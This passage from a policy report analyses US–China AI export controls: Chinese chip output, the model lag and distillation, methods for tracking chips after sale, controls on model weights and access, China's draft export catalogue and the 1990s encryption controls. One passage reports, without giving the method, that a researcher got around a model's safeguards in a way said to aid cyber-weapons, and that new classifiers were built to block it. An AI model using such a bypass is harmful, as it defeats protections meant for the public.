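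SMIC can still make many of the dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. In the firm's baseline forecast, Ascend dies need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Memory is the tighter limit. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but had enough fast memory for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that CXMT, China's leading maker of this memory, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines and some other advanced tools.

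If memory limits Huawei's output, extra orders cannot raise it much in the short term. Selling H200s to China would then add to Chinese compute without taking many sales from Huawei, because Huawei was already selling what it could make. In the longer term, orders for Huawei's chips pay for new plants and give engineers a reason to learn its software. Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the software was still unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

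The evidence so far suggests that the controls made China more determined to make its own chips but kept its output well below what it needs. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 reveal little more about how many chips China can make itself, because so many of Huawei's dies may have come from Taiwan. Its output after that stock runs out will be a better measure.

### Whether less compute has meant weaker models

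The usual way to measure China's lag is to find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026) puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, although the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. ServerNews gives the same two figures, citing IFP.

Other measures give a different impression of the gap between American and Chinese models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 per cent on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. On Arena's scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Yet a joint US–UK assessment found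 that Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026 by the Chinese developer Moonshot, was significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks, which matter more for non-proliferation than whether people like a chatbot's answers.

A 16-fold shortage of compute has produced a lag of only months, partly because algorithmic progress spreads between companies through published papers, open models and staff who change jobs. A company with a sixteenth of the compute can match last year's frontier model if training that model now takes a sixteenth as much compute as it did then.

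Suppose Chinese developers know all the same methods as American ones and differ only in compute. McGuire says the compute used in frontier training runs grows 4.2 times a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, the frontier's effective compute grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 times a year. The lag in years is then

log(16) / log(12.6) ≈ 1.09

or about 13 months. According to Heffernan, IFP also arrived at 13 months. It concluded that Chinese developers make up about half of this through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

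This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve, and nobody knows that with any precision. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The same formula then gives very different lags:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Lag from a 16-fold compute gap |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 13 months |
| 10 times | 9 months |
| 40 times | 6.5 months |
| 60 times | 6 months |

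At 40 times a year, the gap in compute would explain the whole lag without any distillation. The 16-fold ratio is uncertain too. CNAS cites an Epoch estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's compute in early 2025. Three-quarters of 20 million is 15 million, only about five times ChinaTalk's figure for China. A five-fold gap implies a lag of less than eight months even with slow algorithmic progress. These totals include the chips that serve users, so they do not directly measure training compute, but they show how much the estimated lag depends on the compute ratio.

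Distillation has become a subject of dispute between companies. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI similarly accused people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic says Chinese developers have come close to American models only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Because Anthropic has a commercial stake, its explanation needs independent support.

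If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the measured lag makes the controls look weaker than they are, because Chinese developers would fall further behind if American companies stopped the copying. In that case, chip controls also cannot keep a capability from spreading once an American company sells access to it.

The comparison also doesn't show how much compute China would have without controls. A lack of money could explain some of the shortage, since 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together. DeepSeek's success is also weak evidence of what a company could do under effective controls. Jacobs says that DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips before the latest bans and trains its models in China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of DeepSeek's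 success to failures in the early controls.

Still, more chips would probably help Chinese developers. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper of December 2025. More chips would also let it serve more people, as Heim argued. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers' frontier models by some months and held back the scale of their services by more than that, but there is not enough evidence to separate the delay from the effects of money, copying and better algorithms.

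### Data that would settle it

Most of the missing numbers already exist in company or government records. Data-centre operators know how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and BIS could publish totals from the screening records that exporters must now collect, without naming anyone. It could also publish how many H200s it has licensed and how many have shipped. Smuggling is harder to measure, but inspectors could check whether a random sample of exported servers were still where the seller said they were. The share missing would replace Epoch's guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Engineers could open a sample of new Ascend chips to see whether TSMC or SMIC made the dies.

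To connect compute with capability, researchers would need to know the size of each large Chinese training run, the chips it used and how much of its training data came from American models. American and Chinese developers could test how much distillation helps by training two otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without.

The November 2026 rule may provide the best natural experiment so far. Lin reports that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than some other developers on data centres abroad, whereas DeepSeek trains in China. From February 2027, existing operators will need permission to keep serving Moonshot and Alibaba. If the rule works, the two companies' next models should fall behind DeepSeek's after that date. A source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about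 six months to more than a year.

Early delays to model releases are weak evidence of the rule's effect. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late in November, within days of the rule taking effect and months before the deadline for existing operators. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and their efforts could slow the same developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects those efforts to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of compute to affect the large training runs behind new ones. Researchers could therefore track delays to updates separately from delays to new flagship models.

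## How chips could be tracked after sale

Estimates of smuggling vary widely, partly because nobody routinely checks where AI chips are once buyers have them. Regular checks would narrow these estimates. They would also make licence terms more useful, because buyers who expect checks have a reason to comply for as long as the chips are worth using.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks. Authorities have to track new AI chips (such as Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs) from the factory into monitored data centres, stop anyone using those data centres to break the agreement, and find existing chips that their owners have hidden. Export controls mainly require tracking new chips. The table lists the available tools from least to most intrusive.

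| Tool | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who must cooperate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions and customer checks | Forbidden owners or tenants, implausible orders | False statements with convincing paperwork | Sellers, buyers, cloud operators | In use |
| End-use visits | Chips missing on the day | Anything that happens later | The site's operator and the host government | In use |
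| Registry of chip identities | Unrecorded resales, conflicting claims to a chip | False entries, chips sold before it began | Chipmakers and every later owner | Proposed |
| Chain of custody with random audits | Large losses | Small losses, forbidden users | Every owner, and the auditors' host countries | Proposed |
| Location checks | Chips that cannot show they are near their declared site | Who is using the chip | Chipmakers and data-centre operators | In use on some chips |
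| Limits built into the chip | Use beyond what a licence allows | What the work is for | Chip designers and a licensing authority | Proposed, no working prototype |

### Customer checks and site visits

American exporters have to screen their buyers, and since November 2026 they often have to screen the customers who rent chips from those buyers too. Customer checks are the main way to learn who is using rented chips. Cloud operators have much of this information because they bill customers by the number of chips they use and how long they use them. Ansari rates these billing records as a monitoring tool that governments could use now.

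Software can also estimate what a customer is doing from the power its chips draw and the data they exchange. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose users were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested them on users who are trying to hide their activity. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs and the software misjudged 5 per cent of each kind, it would catch 95 of the runs but wrongly flag 495 other jobs, which would create a lot of work for investigators. Each data-centre operator sees only its own customers, so regulators would have to combine records from several companies to notice one customer renting from all of them.

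BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which officials visit to see whether exported chips are at the location given in the licence. BIS usually needs the host government's agreement. A visit gives good evidence about one site on one day, but someone could move the chips the following week. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that BIS's "extremely constrained resources" have made it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling.

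The Commerce and Justice departments say that the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. But charges usually come long after the chips have gone. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which went to the House, would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The rewards could bring in evidence that officials would never find themselves, but BIS would need more investigators to follow it up.

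### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in Epoch's smuggling estimates, is the best-known case of suspected diversion. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* summarises an unusual joint statement about the company that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November 2026. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation, but neither department has disclosed any charges.

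Those steps are on the official record, but where the chips went is still disputed. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes a New York Times investigation which alleged that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's chips and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Renting the chips to Chinese companies from abroad would mostly have been lawful at the time, unlike sending them to China.

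The strongest claim of physical diversion comes from one unnamed Indonesian official, cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). He said police had found racks but no GPUs at a Megaspeed subsidiary, and that investigators believed much of its hardware had gone on to China. Malaysia's trade ministry was investigating whether another subsidiary had re-exported chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, while the prime minister said there was no evidence any had left the country. Singapore has brought criminal charges over 917 servers, but against other companies.

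Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Singapore's police found too little evidence to accuse Alice Huang of offences over suspected false declarations, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They were still investigating the company and six other people. News organisations have also reported that officials suspected her of spying for China. Reuters could not verify these reports, and even if true, they would not show where the chips are.

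Seventeen months after the inspection, no government had said publicly where all of Megaspeed's chips were. With a record of each chip and its location, investigators could at least have looked for particular chips instead of trying to reconstruct years of shipments across several countries.

### Registries and random audits

Recent AI chips would make a registry like Belfield's easier to run because each chip's identity can be checked electronically. Each chip holds its own secret key, which it uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If a chip registered to a company in Malaysia came in for repair from a different company, the repairer or manufacturer would notice the mismatch.

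The registry would have to start at the factory, where few companies would need supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins advanced chips to their memory. They compare eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a registry, but only two include a way to detect illegal trade. This is a weakness because a registry contains only what people report to it.

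In a chain of custody, the seller and buyer would both confirm each handover. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a company in a third country that imports chips lawfully, sends them on to China and then disappears. The records would identify that company, but a government cannot fine a company that no longer exists. The government could instead hold the previous seller partly responsible, which would encourage sellers to choose their customers more carefully.

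Auditors would then compare the record with the actual chips. They wouldn't have to look at all of them. Suppose an operator has 20,000 chips on record but has secretly passed on 1,000, which is 5 per cent. An auditor chooses 60 chips at random and asks to see them. The chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The result would be nearly the same if the operator had 200,000 chips and had passed on 10,000, because it depends on the share that is missing. Nvidia could account for only about 63 per cent of the chips that Megaspeed imported. With that large a share unaccounted for, an auditor who picked just ten chips at random from the import records would have had a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

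Random audits are much worse at finding small losses. If only 20 of the 20,000 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 6 per cent chance of revealing it, and the auditor would need to check about 2,800 to have a 95 per cent chance. Audits would therefore help most against a company that supplies chips for large training runs, and would do little to stop a small group from getting one or two servers.

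The auditor has to choose which chips to inspect and give the owner little notice. A missing chip also needs an explanation before anyone treats it as diverted, since the owner may have sent it for repair or thrown it away.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a random message over the internet, and the chip signs it to prove its identity and sends it back. Because the signals cannot travel faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

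A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In practice, cables rarely run straight, equipment along the route delays the signal and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If these delays took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km. But the server measures only the total time, so it has to use the looser limit of 1,000 km.

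Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so the check is better at confirming that a chip is in a permitted place than at proving that it has left. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China or on a slow connection in Malaysia. In a country that borders China, the reply must be much faster to rule out China. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

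Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites a report in Tech Times. That is usually precise enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres. The checks also don't show who is renting the chip. Chips in Johor used by a Chinese company would pass every location check, so these checks cannot enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access by themselves.

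Transformer reported in 2025 that researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool is free and lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

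Nvidia says its tracking tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside the company has checked this figure. Those GPUs would be only about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide, though their total includes other makers' chips. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement begins. Voltgrid News says that the tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, and that a well-resourced adversary might be able to falsify a location. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

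Congress may soon require chip tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The department would have to rely on techniques already feasible at enactment, so chipmakers could use existing features instead of designing new hardware.

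Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. PolicyRisk adds in a summary that the department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet passed that package,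 although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the president signed it at the end of December and the 180-day deadline were kept, the requirement would apply by the end of June 2027.

Eastland describes the required feature as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which is broader than the 2025 wording. If the final law allows either, exporters could cover older chips by counting them regularly. The effect would depend on who counted them, since an operator diverting chips could report a false count.

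### Limits built into the chip

The tools described so far only report a problem, and someone then has to act on it. Some researchers want the chip itself to stop working when its owner breaks the terms of a licence. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip receives a "usage allowance", which falls with every authorised calculation. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip needs a newly signed licence to continue. An allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would let an H100 run at full speed for 30 days. If someone diverted that chip, the authority could refuse to renew the licence, and the chip would stop working once its allowance ran out, even if nobody knew where it was.

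This design would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors in each. Together they would use about half of one per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would seal the AI chip and a separate security processor in a case, with all data passing through the security processor. This would be easier to protect, but one fault could defeat the whole system, and nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option would adapt the counters that the H100 already uses to track its operations. Ansari thinks this would be the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers built those counters to find faults.

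None of these limits would show whether a calculation was for a hospital or a weapons programme. They would also give whoever signs the licences power over every customer's data centre, so foreign governments might prefer less capable chips that nobody could switch off. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If companies started at the end of 2026, these limits would not be common until between 2032 and 2034.

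### When a rival must trust the inspector

BIS can act on secret intelligence, accept Nvidia's records and refuse the next licence without showing anyone its evidence, so it doesn't need China to believe its findings. The international agencies proposed by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues would have to convince governments that distrust one another. If the United States and China were both members, an American company's tracking software would not be enough, because China could suspect it of revealing secrets or letting Washington disable Chinese data centres. Americans would have the same doubts about software from Huawei.

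An international inspector would need tools that both sides could examine. Ansari mentions security processors with published designs. Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use and network traffic with their own equipment, which would work on any maker's chips. For random audits, each government could supply half of the random numbers used to choose the sample, so that neither could control it. It is probably impossible to build equipment that no state could defeat. Ansari argues for a standard similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with equipment that shows whether someone has interfered with it.

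Under a mutual agreement, inspectors would also have more chips to check. They would need access to data centres in Virginia as well as Guizhou, and to Chinese chips that are not in Nvidia's records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

They conclude that finding hidden chips will become too difficult before the other two tasks do. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling towers look unusual on a building of that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In a test on satellite images, one classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The evidence comes from a single small study, and intelligence agencies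 may well do better.

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The table shows how long such a site would take to complete a training run at each proposal's limit, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Limit on a training run | Proposal | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1 month |
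| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | 8 years |

Satellites might be enough to enforce the highest limit if nobody tried to hide a site from them. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state actively hiding its chips might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months. To enforce the limit Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites than satellites can detect.

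Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still a large number, but reliable tracking of new chips would stop it growing, and the chips already hidden would gradually become obsolete. A country would therefore have less reason to fear a rival's secret stockpile if it joined an agreement after the rival had tracked chips for years than if it joined today.

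An international agency would also need governments to act on what it found, because it could only report a missing shipment. The countries that make the chips would have to decide whether to stop selling them, whereas BIS can itself refuse a company its next shipment.

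## Export controls on AI models

A company that loses its supply of new chips falls behind within a few years, but one that already has a model's weights can copy them as often as it likes and needs nothing more from the seller. Export law has long covered blueprints and software, so it can cover weights too. However, governments disagree about what counts as exporting a model, and some kinds of export are much harder to stop than others.

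### Four ways to export a model

A developer can send a model's weights to a foreign company, publish them, let foreigners use the model online, or employ a foreign national to work on it.

| Transaction | What the foreigner gets | How a government can enforce a ban | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending weights | A working copy | Licences, and checks on the developer's security and records | Punish the sender; press the recipient to delete the file |
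| Publishing weights | A working copy, for anyone | An order to the developer before release | Almost nothing |
| Access through a website or programming interface | Answers | An order to the developer at any time | Have the account closed |
| Employing a foreign national | Whatever the job requires, perhaps the weights | Limits on what staff can open | Withdraw access, though not what the employee has learned |

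Customs officers cannot check for a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) when they are sent over a network. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 27 minutes. A licence rule therefore mainly restrains companies that want to comply. It does little to prevent theft unless it also requires developers to protect their weights.

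Online access is easier to stop because the developer runs the model itself and can refuse further requests. But it has to know who the user is, and a customer can hide their identity by using a reseller or a server in another country. Employers know their staff's nationality, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a ban on access by foreign staff could remove some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model, and would make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

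American export law most clearly covers sending a model's weights abroad. It exempts published software, and whether it covers online access to a model is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's question releases no technology. The user of an online model never sees its weights or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, not just make access possible.

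Commerce could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. The essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can do this laboriously, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which an answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyber-attacks. That could justify blocking some answers but hardly all. Cremean describes a bill that would avoid the problem by giving BIS explicit authority over exports of certain AI systems.

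### The American control on closed weights

BIS first put models on its control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That threshold is five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Exporters needed a licence for every country, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies. But companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

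According to National Law Review, a foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained anywhere in facilities built around American chips. A Malaysian developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send it to a customer in Thailand. American cloud companies also had to watch for foreign-owned customers who trained a model in the United States and took the weights home. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that cloud companies could be liable for aiding and abetting such a violation, and advised them to ask customers about their plans.

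BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if its training had passed 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This was sensible, since a buyer who was refused the closed model could download something better. But it also let foreign developers affect how long American controls lasted. If an American company released a closed model and a Chinese company released a better open one six months later, the American company would no longer need a licence for its model.

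BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the control's effectiveness is unknown. The text stayed in the regulations, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

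American rules still affect some weights indirectly. To receive H200 chips under the January 2026 policy, cloud companies must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. BIS can enforce that promise by refusing to license more chips, leverage it lacks when it licenses only model weights.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The first export control that the US government enforced on access to an AI model came in a private letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, a few days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched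 both models off for everyone.

The order followed a warning from Amazon, where a researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber-weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to keep the capability from foreigners. The administration later also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

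Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that a transaction needs a licence. It has often sent such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to nearly all foreigners, including Canadians. The Harvard Law Review essay says BIS could not have relied on ECCN 4E091 because BIS had rescinded that entry. GAO had concluded otherwise a month earlier, but the entry would have been little use here anyway because it covers model weights, which users never receive.

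BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The letter granting this access, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again to users worldwide the next day. National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

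By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden requests. It said they stopped the techniques in Amazon's report 99.9 per cent of the time but would also flag more harmless coding questions. CyberScoop reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested them. The government thus used an export control to obtain better safeguards that apply to every user, American or foreign, a use closer to domestic safety regulation than to keeping technology in the country.

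The letter took effect within hours, far faster than any chip control. It was also very imprecise, cutting off Americans along with everyone else for 19 days. Developers could make future orders more precise by verifying customers' identities in advance, though some people would still try false documents or borrowed accounts. The greater damage may be to foreign confidence. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight.

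### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 23 of the additions concern AI, of which six would be bans and 17 would be licence requirements.

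A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

1. Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. The model is at a "global leading level", which means the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training. ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold. The largest had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. If Chinese training runs grew 4.2 times a year, the rate McGuire gives for the frontier, they would pass the threshold in a little over a year.

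Four Chinese models already passed the parameter test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Parameters catch models that the compute test misses because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. A common estimate of training compute is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Assuming Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion pieces of text, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could, however, stay below the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

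The ranking test is harder to avoid. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. The ministries have not named a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A model also has no public ranking before its release, when the developer would need to know whether to apply for a licence.

The draft also restricts exports of models based on their training data. China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and require licences for many models trained on "important data", even if the data never left the country. It would also ban exports of some technology for generating malicious code.

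*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry excluded access through programming interfaces, websites, apps and online software from the proposed export controls. By contrast, Washington's letter in June cut off users of models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers. The Chinese approach protects a developer's know-how from competitors but does little to stop a foreign criminal who only needs a model's answers. ChinaTalk sees the large-model entries mainly as protection for intellectual property. The ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026).

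The ministries also exempt technology that is already public from the draft, and they promise automatic licences for open-source releases, for models that Chinese companies run on their own clouds abroad, and for cross-border research. Shivam cites an analyst who finds it unclear how the automatic licences would work. ChinaTalk notes that exempting public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, so the draft could speed up releases that a stricter version would prevent.

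A registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the new catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they sell any of the listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad (including by licensing weights), or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. Transfers already under way must also be registered. The rule on foreign ownership would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed that purchase after a security review. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-source releases, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the duty as unsettled as of 20 November.

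The consultation closed on 15 November without an immediate decision. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said the final scope was still to come. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposals.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

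The United States has tried before to stop the export of software that anyone can copy. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and users soon copied it abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not stop exports of printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

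Companies that obeyed the rules sold a weaker product abroad. American web browsers used 128-bit keys at home but typically 40-bit keys in export versions. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to search them and found the right one in eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many for anyone to search.

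Foreign companies supplied the encryption products that US companies were restricted from exporting. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of the restrictions. Companies could then export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a review, and people could publish source code if they notified the government.

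The controls kept strong encryption out of many everyday products for several years, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. Anyone determined to get strong encryption still could. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could exploit this.

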